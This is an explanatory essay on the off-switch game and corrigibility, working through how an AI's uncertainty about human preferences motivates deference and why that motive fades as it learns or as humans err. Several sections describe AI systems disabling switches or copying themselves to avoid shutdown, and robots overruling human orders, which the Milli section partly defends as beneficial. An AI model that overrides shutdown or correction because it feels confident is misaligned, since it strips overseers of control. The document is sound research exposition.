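# Why deference based on uncertainty about human objectives weakens as a machine learns

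## How can uncertainty about what people want make a machine accept being switched off?

The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that shuts down when people tell it to, does not try to prevent or cause the order, and is otherwise competent. It is part of the wider topic of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept human attempts to correct it or shut it down. One well-known proposal for addressing both is to have the agent pursue whatever people want, but leave it unsure what that is. When someone reaches for the off switch, the agent learns something about its goal, which gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

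*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible agent. Such an agent should tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It should not deceive or manipulate the programmers, it should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the fault, and any new agents it builds should behave the same way. The paper focuses on the shutdown problem, a narrower version of these requirements, because it is simple enough to state mathematically.

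Most software does not resist being switched off. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which does not model the possibility that people could shut it down and has no means of stopping them. The problem arises when an agent models that possibility and can act to prevent it, for example by disabling the switch, copying itself to another server or making threats. Such an agent can have a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while it is running. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and defend itself against anyone who might interfere.

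Soares and colleagues show why it is hard to make an agent accept shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down. Their agent earns utility from its ordinary task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed bonus for shutting down if somebody does. If the bonus is too small, the agent will sacrifice some of its task to keep the button unpressed. If the bonus is too large, the agent will sacrifice some of its task to get the button pressed, and it might behave badly on purpose, since the button is meant to be used against bad behaviour. A bonus exactly equal to what the task could have earned removes both incentives and leaves the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Thornley proves more generally that agents that prefer the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, agents that prefer it pressed will try to cause it, and agents discriminating enough to be useful will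 often have one of these preferences.

Indifference to being switched off is a rather weak goal, because it gives an agent no positive reason to keep its switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; published in conference proceedings in 2017) presents a model meant to provide that reason, and most discussion of the uncertainty proposal begins with it.

### Some terms from decision theory

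Utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome. An option's expected utility is its average utility, found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) retells an example from the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can take pictures only if the weather is fine. Suppose good pictures are worth 10 to him, a wasted trip −4 and a day at home 0, and he thinks there is a 50% chance of fine weather. Going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is higher than the 0 from staying home, so he goes.

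His probability of one half is a prior, the probability he holds before seeing some piece of evidence. Suppose he looks at a barometer that rises before 80% of fine days and 20% of wet ones. If it is rising, his probability of fine weather increases to 0.8. This is his posterior, the probability he holds after taking the evidence into account. He reached it by conditionalization, the rule that the new probability of something should equal its old probability given the evidence.

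The statistician L. J. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. The off-switch game models the robot as an agent of this kind.

### The game and its payoffs

AI researchers usually ignore uncertainty about what an outcome is worth, with good reason. In the standard models, an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is right behaves exactly as if it had their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds only if the agent can't learn more about its reward. A human who can switch the agent off breaks that condition, because her decision depends on what she wants and so gives the agent information about its reward.

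The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but she can't write her preferences down in a form the robot could read. The robot's only aim is to get her as much utility as possible, and it starts with a prior over U. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which covers any way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero by convention. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

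| Robot's move | Payoff if the human's choice is "go ahead" | Payoff if her choice is "switch off" |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait for the human | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

There is one payoff per cell because the robot has no interests apart from hers.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action proceed when it is worth U. Waiting then brings in E[π(U)U] on average, where E stands for the expectation under the robot's beliefs: she gets U when she agrees and nothing when she refuses. Without her, the robot would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off, worth 0. The incentive to defer is the gap between the two:

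Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive the robot does best by waiting. If it is negative the robot does best by deciding alone. Taking away the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of two differences, so the same quantity can also take this form:

Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[U π(U)] }

The left-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of acting, which equals the harm her refusals prevent minus the good they block. The right-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, which equals the good her approvals allow minus the harm they allow.

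### The hotel

The standard illustration comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) goes through it step by step. Alice's personal assistant, a machine named Rob, must decide whether to book her into an expensive hotel without knowing how she would feel about it. Its prior over U is uniform from −40 to 60, so every value in that range is equally likely.

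The average of that range is 10, so booking without asking is worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Rob can also ask Alice first. Six tenths of the range lies above zero, so Rob expects her to agree with probability 0.6, and the hotel is worth 30 on average in those cases. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ = 18 − 10 = 8.

That 8 comes entirely from the bookings she would stop. Rob thinks there is a 40% chance that she dislikes the hotel, in which case booking it would be worth −20 to her on average. Letting her stop those bookings therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

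Neth also runs the example with a much more confident Rob, whose prior is uniform from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does best by asking, but Δ has fallen to 0.5. Evidence usually makes an agent more confident, so the incentive to ask can fade as the machine learns.

Asking also helps when Rob is pessimistic. With a prior that runs from −60 to 40, Rob would drop the idea if left to itself. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Δ is again 8, but the gain now comes from bookings that Alice would approve and Rob would have dropped.

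### Why a rational human gives the robot no reason to disable the switch

The human counts as rational if she lets the action proceed whenever U is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that Δ is never negative when the human is rational. If the robot also gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive, so waiting is better than any other move.

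With a rational human, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its value is the larger of U and 0. That value is never below U or 0, so its average is at least max{E[U], 0}, and Δ ≥ 0. Substituting the rational policy into the second formula for Δ makes the left-hand term the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss when it is. The right-hand term becomes the probability that U is positive times the average gain when it is. If U can be either positive or negative, both terms are above zero, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is also above zero.

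The argument holds for any robot that is not completely confident. In lecture slides, Russell explains the robot's reasoning in everyday terms. The human will reach for the switch only if the robot is making a mistake. The robot can't tell for itself what would count as a mistake, but it wants to avoid making one, so it should leave her free to press the switch. Russell has since built a research programme on the idea. He proposes replacing AI's standard model, in which people give the machine a fixed objective, with one in which the machine's uncertainty about the true objective makes it more controllable and deferential.

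Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U, so Δ is no longer an average over possible values of U. If U is positive, the robot's best choice without consulting the human is to act, and Δ = −U(1 − π(U)), which is negative unless the human is sure to agree. If U is negative, its best choice is to switch off, and Δ = Uπ(U), which is negative unless she is sure to refuse. So when the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

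A robot that is certain what a rational human wants gains nothing by deferring, because both expressions are then exactly zero. It is indifferent, roughly like Soares and colleagues' agent with its carefully balanced bonus. Even a small chance of human error then makes deferring the worse choice. If Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, and thinks there is a one in twenty chance that she will refuse by mistake, Δ is −0.5 and Rob does best to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see nothing wrong with this. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the right thing to do is clear and the passenger's judgment is poor. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

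The same pattern also appears in a different model. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences, and the robot uses her message to estimate her utilities before it decides what to do. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

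The robot is uncertain about U, the value of an action, which depends on facts as well as on tastes. A robot that knew Alice's likes and dislikes perfectly could still be unsure whether the hotel has a building site next door. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote: a human with a key piece of information that the robot lacks may know that a plan the robot thinks is excellent would be disastrous. So learning everything about a person's preferences would not by itself put the robot in the position of Corollary 1.

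### A switch that goes off at random

Suppose a faulty circuit controls the off switch and lets the robot proceed with probability p, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth pE[U], which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting immediately. So the robot never gains by waiting instead of choosing the better of those two, and it loses whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1 and E[U] isn't 0.

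In the hotel example, suppose the faulty circuit approves 60% of the time, as often as Rob expects Alice to. Leaving the decision to the circuit is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, compared with 10 for booking outright and 18 for asking Alice. Asking Alice is worth 12 points more than relying on the circuit entirely because she approves the right bookings.

In statistical terms, the value of waiting splits into two parts:

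E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The product is the value the robot would expect if the switch were pressed at random, and it is never higher than the value of deciding alone. Any positive incentive to accept the switch must therefore come from the covariance, which measures how closely the human's approval tracks the value of the action. A robot that regards her as a hazard like lightning treats the covariance as zero, so it has good reason to protect itself from her. It has a positive incentive to accept the switch only if it believes that she presses it because the action is bad.

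### The likeness to Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to an older result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell traces earlier versions to Hosiasson in 1931, to Savage, and to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Good's theorem applies to someone who has several acts to choose from and can first make an observation without losing any utility by doing so. If she maximises expected utility and will update by conditionalization, then observing first is never worse in expectation than choosing straight away, and it is strictly better if some result would change her choice.

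Without checking the barometer, the photographer would travel, for an expected value of 3. If the barometer is rising, travelling is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. If it is falling, travelling is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2, so he stays at home and gets 0. The two readings are equally likely, so checking first is worth 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.6, which is 0.6 more than travelling without checking.

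Good's proof generalises this. Write the possible results of the observation as E₁, E₂ and so on, and the acts as A₁, A₂ and so on. Then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ E[u(Aⱼ) | Eₖ] ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × E[u(Aⱼ) | Eₖ]

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right she chooses without seeing the result and so picks one act for all of them. She can't do worse on the left, because she could still choose that same act every time.

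In the off-switch game, the acts are "book" and "do nothing", and the observation is Alice's answer. If she is rational, she says no exactly when U is negative, so Rob learns the sign of U from her answer. Rob's best act is then to book after a yes and do nothing after a no, which is what happens when it waits. So Δ is the value of learning the sign of U.

The photographer, however, reads the barometer and then decides for himself, while Rob leaves the decision to Alice. The two arrangements give the same outcome unless Alice makes a mistake, and one of Neth's objections is based on that difference.

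### What the result needs

The theorem assumes that the robot already aims at the human's utility, and it doesn't show how to give a machine that aim. Nor does it protect against a designer's mistake in the rule the machine uses to infer from human behaviour what people want. Before the game existed, Soares and colleagues had warned that a system uncertain about its utility function would still resist its programmers' attempts to correct an error in that rule.

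The robot's prior has to give some probability to the action being harmful. If it gives none to U being negative, the left-hand term in the formula for Δ can't be positive, whether or not the action is actually harmful. The robot also has to believe that the human knows whether the action is good for her and will respond accordingly. Her actual judgment isn't enough, because every expectation in the game is the robot's own. If the robot believes she judges badly, it won't defer to her, even if she judges well.

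The argument for always asking also assumes that waiting has no downside. If asking makes Alice worse off by c, through delay or annoyance, Rob should ask only when Δ is greater than c. In the first hotel case, Δ is large enough that asking is worthwhile even if it annoys her a good deal. In the confident case, Δ is only 0.5 for a hotel that could be worth 90 to her, so almost any annoyance would outweigh the benefit of asking. For some decisions, people are too slow to be asked at all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of trading stocks in milliseconds.

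In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this among the model's important limitations, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn about U from those sources, and then decide for itself. The game is also played only once, while real oversight goes on for a long time.

A last condition is that the order to shut down matters only as evidence about the value of one proposed action, as it does in the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as part of a game in which a robot assists a human whose preferences it does not fully know, and it gives the robot explicit moves for blocking or causing its own shutdown. But the shutdown command in that game is more like the emergency stop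 on a machine, because its utility does not depend on the task. Someone who wants an emergency stop wants it to work even when the robot has excellent grounds for thinking the task is going well, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the theorem but disputes how much we can conclude from it about real machines. He argues that an AI agent might not value learning about our preferences, and that even one that does might not expect to learn what our preferences really are.

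The objection about learning starts from Good's assumption, in his theorem, that the agent maximises expected utility. There are respectable alternatives. Some decision theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent will sometimes turn down free evidence because it might mislead. Others let an agent hold a set of probability functions when it has too little information to settle on one. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents of this second kind, given the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

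The agent also has to be certain that it will conditionalize. Neth doubts that an advanced machine would or should be certain of this. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and any physical system that understands its own situation will allow for the chance that its updating goes wrong. If it assigns any probability above zero to such an error, there is some situation in which it maximises expected utility by refusing free information. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* says that Good's conclusion is "clearly false" without the presuppositions of the proof.

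This is a fair criticism of Good's theorem, but it has less force against the off-switch game than it first seems to, because the game needs much weaker assumptions. When the human is rational, waiting yields the larger of U and 0, so for every value of U it is at least as good as acting or switching off. An agent can favour such an option without precise probabilities or expected utility; it only has to accept something that never turns out worse. And if Alice's decision takes effect directly, Rob has no updating to do, so it doesn't matter that Rob might update badly. Neth makes much the same distinction in a footnote, where aversion to information blocks deference only if Rob hears the answer and then chooses for itself. Sensitivity to bad outcomes may even help, since a veto can prevent them.

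The complaint about misleading signals is harder to answer. Suppose Alice's answer fails to match her real preference with probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, for strategic reasons or out of politeness, or deceiving herself. Neth calculates that the confident Rob, whose prior runs from −10 to 90, does better to book without asking once ε passes about 1.2%.

That figure is easy to check with the more general version of the game that Wängberg and colleagues developed, which works for any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. All the robot needs is the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good and the average loss if it is bad, and how likely the human is to decide correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting when the losses that her correct refusals prevent outweigh the gains that her mistaken refusals throw away. For the confident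 Rob the condition is

0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5 > 0.9 × ε × 45

which holds only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. For the original Rob, with its prior from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 8(1 − ε) > 18ε, and the limit is 8/26, or about 31%. So a Rob that is really unsure will put up with an Alice who gets it wrong almost a third of the time. Neth's example has its bite because he chose a Rob that was already 90% sure. He says as much himself: whatever the error rate, however small, one can construct a Rob confident enough to stop asking.

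Learning can be valuable even when answers are unreliable. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents who update on uncertain evidence, so a crackling phone line alone gives Rob no reason to hang up. Neth agrees that his Rob values learning, but deferring to Alice differs from reading the barometer because it hands over the decision. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to her is worth a little under 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever she said. A machine like that will listen and then go ahead anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

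One could reply that such a robot is behaving properly. If it has good grounds for thinking that the hotel is right and that Alice's refusal is probably a mistake, then overruling her serves her, much as the car serves the toddler. Neth grants this for a robot with a reasonable prior over human preferences, but worries about a robot with a strange one. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would ask, so designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly. But once the robot allows for human error, whether it asks depends on its prior, and a good prior is presumably as hard to write down as a good reward function.

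The limit on ε depends only on the ratio between the losses and gains that the robot foresees, so multiplying every utility by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. If a robot foresees losses and gains from this plan in the same ratio as the confident Rob does for the hotel, it will go ahead without asking at the same 1.2% limit. High stakes make the robot more cautious only if its prior already treats the orange sky as a serious loss, and the prior may be wrong about that.

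It is harder to say how often this would happen. Neth argues that misleading signals are common, that a single refusal to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that anyone who thinks such refusals will be rare needs to argue for it. Defenders of "provably beneficial" AI, Russell's name for his goal, therefore face an awkward choice between assumptions that prove the machine defers but may not be true of real machines, and weaker assumptions that do not prove it. Neth's examples establish only that deference can fail. Whether it will fail in a given machine depends mostly on how sure that machine has become of what people want, and how unreliable it takes them to be.

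A different approach is to try to build agents that have no preference about when they shut down, whatever they come to believe about what people want, so that they don't need a reason to defer.

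## How does the reason to defer shrink as the machine learns?

Rob's incentive to ask about the hotel was 8 when it was unsure what Alice would think, and 0.5 when it was fairly confident. More generally, suppose Rob can learn about U from something other than Alice's decision, such as her past bookings or a review of the hotel. Given Rob's current beliefs, such evidence can't raise the incentive to defer on average, and it lowers the average incentive whenever it might change what Rob would do without asking Alice.

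### Why the incentive cannot rise on average

Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of Rob's best option without Alice, and evidence affects these two quantities differently.

The value of waiting, E[π(U)U], is an average over the values U might take, weighted by Rob's probabilities. As long as Alice's policy π stays fixed, it is linear in Rob's beliefs, so its value at a belief halfway between two others is the average of its values at those two. The value of the best solo option, max{E[U], 0}, is convex. At the halfway belief it is at most the average of its values at the other two, because Rob has to choose one act to cover both possibilities, while with either of the sharper beliefs it could choose the act that suits that belief. Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the best solo option, which makes it concave, so Δ at the halfway belief is at least the average of Δ at the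 other two.

Learning undoes this kind of mixing. If Rob updates by conditionalization, its prior is the average of the posteriors it might end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Write e for a possible piece of evidence and Δ(e) for the incentive to defer after Rob has seen it. Because the value of waiting is linear, its average over the possible evidence is the same as its value beforehand, so

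Σ P(e) Δ(e) = E[π(U)U] − Σ P(e) max{E[U | e], 0} ≤ Δ

The inequality is Good's theorem again, applied to a robot that decides alone. The average fall in Δ equals the value of the evidence to such a robot. Rob's reason to consult Alice was the value of the information in her answer, and whatever Rob learns elsewhere reduces that value.

In the original example, Rob's prior over U is uniform from −40 to 60. If a review told Rob whether U is above or below 10, the two results would be equally likely. If U is above 10, Rob knows that the hotel is good, so a faultless Alice could add nothing and Δ is 0. If U is below 10, Rob would drop the idea on its own, but there is a one in five chance that the hotel is good for Alice, with an average U of 5 in that case, so Δ is 1. Δ therefore averages 0.5 with the review, down from 8 without it. The value of Rob's solo option rises by the same 7.5, from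 10 without the review to 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 0 = 17.5 with it.

If Rob could learn U exactly, the information would be worth 8 to it, and the average Δ would fall by 8 however reliable Alice is. It would fall from 8 to 0 if Alice never made mistakes, and from 6.7 to −1.3 if she decided wrongly 5% of the time. Her mistakes lower the incentive's starting value without changing how far it falls on average, so it ends below zero.

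These results hold on average, and a single surprising observation can still raise Δ. The confident Rob, with a prior from −10 to 90, has a Δ of 0.5. Suppose a friend of Alice's tells Rob whether U is below 10. There is an 80% chance that it isn't, and Δ then drops to 0 because Rob has nothing left to ask. But if U is below 10, Rob is left with a range from −10 to 10 and no idea whether to book, so Δ rises to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The average is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, the original figure, because neither answer gives Rob a positive reason to drop the booking without asking. A machine that had stopped asking could start again after a surprise like this, but a designer can't rely on surprises to keep the incentive up, since on average the observations that lower Δ balance or outweigh those that raise it.

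The argument still holds if Rob is unsure how reliable Alice is. Rob can assign joint probabilities to U and her answer, and the value of waiting is linear in those probabilities too. Δ would rise if Rob learned that she is a good judge and fall if Rob learned that she is a poor one, but Rob can't expect it to rise on average.

This argument assumes that the evidence leaves Alice's own decisions unchanged. If Rob shows her the review and it helps her judge the hotel more accurately, waiting becomes more valuable, and Δ could rise on average. This is probably the most hopeful exception, though it helps only if Alice still makes mistakes and can understand what Rob shows her.

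### A worked example with normal distributions

The rate of decline is easiest to see with normal distributions (bell curves). Suppose Rob's prior over U has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and each observation equals U plus independent noise, also with a variance of 4. Each observation carries as much information about U as the prior, so after n observations the variance of Rob's belief about U is 4/(n + 1). The standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, starts at 2 and falls to 1 after three observations and 0.5 after fifteen.

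To isolate the effect of confidence, suppose the observations happen to leave the mean at 1. Rob would then act if left to itself, so with a faultless Alice Δ is just the expected loss that her refusals prevent. For a normal distribution with mean 1 that comes to

Δ = σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. With σ = 2 this gives 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or about 0.396.

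If Alice decides wrongly 5% of the time, whatever the stakes, she prevents only 95% of the losses and gives up 5% of the gains. Gains minus losses must equal the mean of 1, and the losses average Δ, so the gains average 1 + Δ. The machine's incentive to defer to her is therefore 0.95Δ − 0.05(1 + Δ), or 0.9Δ − 0.05.

| Observations | Standard deviation of U | Δ if Alice never errs | Δ if Alice errs 5% of the time |
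|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.396 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.046 |

If Alice never makes mistakes, the machine's incentive to defer shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the incentive becomes negative at the fifth observation and then approaches −0.05, which is the loss from her mistaken refusals when there is nothing left for her to prevent.

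A penalty for asking has the same effect even when Alice is perfect. If the penalty is 0.05, Rob also stops asking at the fifth observation. A smaller penalty only postpones this, and not by much, because Δ shrinks roughly exponentially as observations accumulate. With a penalty of 0.004, Rob stops after about sixteen observations, and a penalty a tenth that size delays this by only about thirteen more.

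In practice the mean would move as data came in. Averaged over all possible observations, Δ with a faultless Alice is 0.396 at the start, 0.093 after three observations and 0.022 after fifteen. These averages fall more slowly than the figures in the table because the mean sometimes drifts close to zero, where Rob doesn't know what to do and Alice's answer is worth more. With the 5% error rate, the averages are 0.306, 0.003 and −0.067.

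Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a more general formula for normally distributed beliefs with mean μ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

π′ is the slope of Alice's policy, that is, how quickly she becomes more likely to approve as U rises. C is the event that she overrules what Rob would have done alone. The first term equals the covariance between her approval and U, on which any positive incentive to accept the switch depends. Written this way it has Rob's variance as a factor, so it shrinks as Rob learns. The second term is what Rob would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

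They apply the formula to a noisily rational human, who usually chooses what is best for her but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. The odds that she approves an action are e^(U/β), where a larger β means more mistakes. The slope of this policy is never more than 1/(4β), so the first term is at most σ²/(4β) and goes to zero as σ does. The second term doesn't, because some chance of a mistaken veto always remains. So for any β above zero and any mean other than zero, enough learning turns Δ negative. How negative it gets depends on when Alice makes mistakes. If she errs only in close calls, Rob gains little by bypassing her when it is sure the action is very good. If she errs 5% of the time whatever the stakes, as in the table, Rob expects to gain more by bypassing her the better it thinks the action is.

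### A robot that learns from orders

The off-switch game takes Rob's confidence as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the robot has to get its confidence from the person who gives it orders.

In their model, a human supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round she orders an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. Both want to maximize the same reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features. Only she knows the weights, but the robot can learn about them from her orders. She is noisily rational, so the probability that she orders an action is proportional to e^(reward/β). For simplicity, each round's situation is independent of the last, so the robot has no reason to experiment and does best to take the action that looks best now.

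Milli and colleagues compare this robot with a blindly obedient one that always does what she says. They measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that its action matches the order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it gets on average than it would by following the order. The advantage can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys, since matching every order would give it exactly the blindly obedient robot's reward.

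In their Theorem 1, the best possible robot averages the weights under its posterior, counting the current order as evidence, and takes the action that scores highest on those averages. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, because it could always have followed the order instead. The advantage is zero in every round only if the robot behaves exactly like the blindly obedient one.

Theorem 2 covers any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights, provided that the estimate converges on the truth and that the robot follows the human's order when several actions tie for best. In the long run, the robot's advantage approaches the maximum, which is the gap between what a perfect human would have achieved and what this human achieves. Its obedience approaches the probability that her order is the best available, because by then it follows her only when she is right.

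According to Theorem 3, the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order rules out every set of weights under which some other action would have been better. All the weights that survive agree that her latest order is best, so their average agrees too. In the other direction, a robot that learns the truth ends up with the maximum advantage. If it nevertheless always obeys, its advantage is zero, so the maximum must be zero and she can't be making mistakes. (This half of the proof needs a prior that doesn't exclude the truth.)

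A much smaller example shows the mechanism. Suppose Alice always prefers coffee to tea but orders tea by mistake 20% of the time. Rob knows that her preference is stable and how often she makes mistakes, but starts with no idea which drink she prefers. It serves whichever drink she has ordered more often so far, or the one she has just ordered if there is a tie.

| Orders so far, including the latest | Chance that Rob follows the latest order | Chance that Alice gets the drink she prefers |
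|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 84% | 90% |
| 5 | 81% | 94% |
| In the limit | 80% | 100% |

A blindly obedient Rob would keep serving the right drink 80% of the time. The learning Rob does better because nearly all the orders it overrules are mistakes.

By the end, obedience overstates Alice's influence. Once Rob has learned her taste, its actions still match 80% of her orders, but only because in those cases she orders what it was going to serve anyway. It would serve coffee even if she ordered tea or said nothing, so it no longer defers to her in the sense of leaving the decision to her.

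Milli and colleagues also simulated the full model, with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, which makes the human about 2.7 times as likely to order an action as one worth 2 less. They drew new weights for each episode and new features for each step from standard normal distributions. Their robot used a maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make her orders so far most probable. This estimate ignores any prior, and they prove that if any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would obey her first order, this one would too. In the simulation, the robot's autonomy advantage was positive and grew to its maximum. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders. When they made the human less rational, the advantage reached a higher maximum but took longer to reach it, because the robot learned less from her orders about what she wanted.

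### Whether the disobedience is a good thing

Milli and colleagues think that a robot in this model should sometimes disobey, because one that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. In their example, a driverless car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident. They argue that in the long run we should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders.

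Within the model, it is hard to fault the robot for deferring less as it learns. The robot and the human share an objective, the robot has an accurate model of how she makes mistakes, and it refuses only orders she would probably withdraw if she thought again. Making this robot more obedient would lead to worse outcomes for her.

Such a robot is hard to rely on as a safeguard. People want an off switch mainly for when the machine is sure it is doing the right thing and they disagree, which is when this kind of robot has the most reason to treat the order as a mistake. The robot cannot tell whether it has correctly learned what Alice wants or confidently learned the wrong thing, and in both cases it will dismiss her order. Milli and colleagues say a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly contain errors, and they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience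 for now.

### When no action by the human can redirect the robot

A robot's confidence can leave a person powerless even if the robot doesn't ignore her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot who take turns to build a shape out of blocks. Only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

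The robot assumes that the person chooses her moves as if she were building alone. Someone who wants A would then always place her block at the side, while someone who wants B would do so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, seeing her place a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, that is only one third, so the robot still thinks B is more likely, puts its own block on top, and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, she only strengthens its belief in B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for B is above two-thirds, a person who wants A has no move that will stop it from building the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term, although it takes full account of everything she does.

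They propose a robot that interprets her moves as attempts to tell it something. Such a robot reasons that someone who wants A has more to gain from signalling with a side block than someone who wants B, who could signal with a block on top. If she is perfectly rational, the robot can learn which she wants from one move, whatever it believed at first, and she can redirect it without giving anything up. This is an improvement, and it shows that how confident a robot must be before correction fails depends partly on how it interprets people. But much like the off-switch game's first theorem, it relies on an idealised human. If she is even slightly unreliable, her move is only finite evidence, and a robot that starts out sufficiently sure she wants B will still build B.

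The trade-off between uncertainty and human error also appears when other agents are involved. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) considers an agent that doesn't know which of two games it is playing and can ask a human for oversight. In its calculations, the agent typically becomes more likely to ask as its uncertainty rises, though this varies a good deal with the pair of games. If the human is likely enough to recommend the worse option, the agent prefers not to ask, however uncertain it is.

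### Evidence from current AI systems

All these results come from calculation or simulations of idealised agents. A direct test would give a trained agent a working off switch, vary how sure it is of the user's goals, and record whether it leaves the switch alone. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, for either assistance-game agents (robots trained to help a person whose goal they don't know) or language models. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves even the theory of repeated interactions to future work.

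The closest experiments measure how often language models ask users what they want. Asking is a weaker form of deference than accepting an off switch. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent asking for clarification keeps control of the decision.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, come closest to varying the model's confidence. They built 25,006 conversational turns around 250 invented users in five languages. In some turns, the user had clearly stated a preference and nothing had contradicted it. In others, the evidence had become ambiguous, or the user had moved on to something new. Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote replies, and a panel of models classified each reply by its main strategy.

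| State of the evidence | Replies that mainly act on the old preference | Replies that mainly ask for information | People who prefer a reply that acts on the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 83% | 7% | 90% |
| Uncertain | 59% | 18% | 9% |
| Revised | 52% | 21% | 6% |

As the theory predicts, the models ask less when the evidence about the user is firmer. More strikingly, even when the evidence is uncertain, most replies act on the old preference without asking, though few people want that.

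It is also unclear whether the models' own uncertainty drives the difference. Dey and colleagues could read the state of the evidence from the internal activations of four open-weight models with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But when they removed or amplified that signal, the models' choice of strategy hardly changed. Dey and colleagues don't rule out that uncertainty affects the replies in some other way. Still, these models may be asking for a different reason than a machine in the off-switch game, which asks because it is uncertain.

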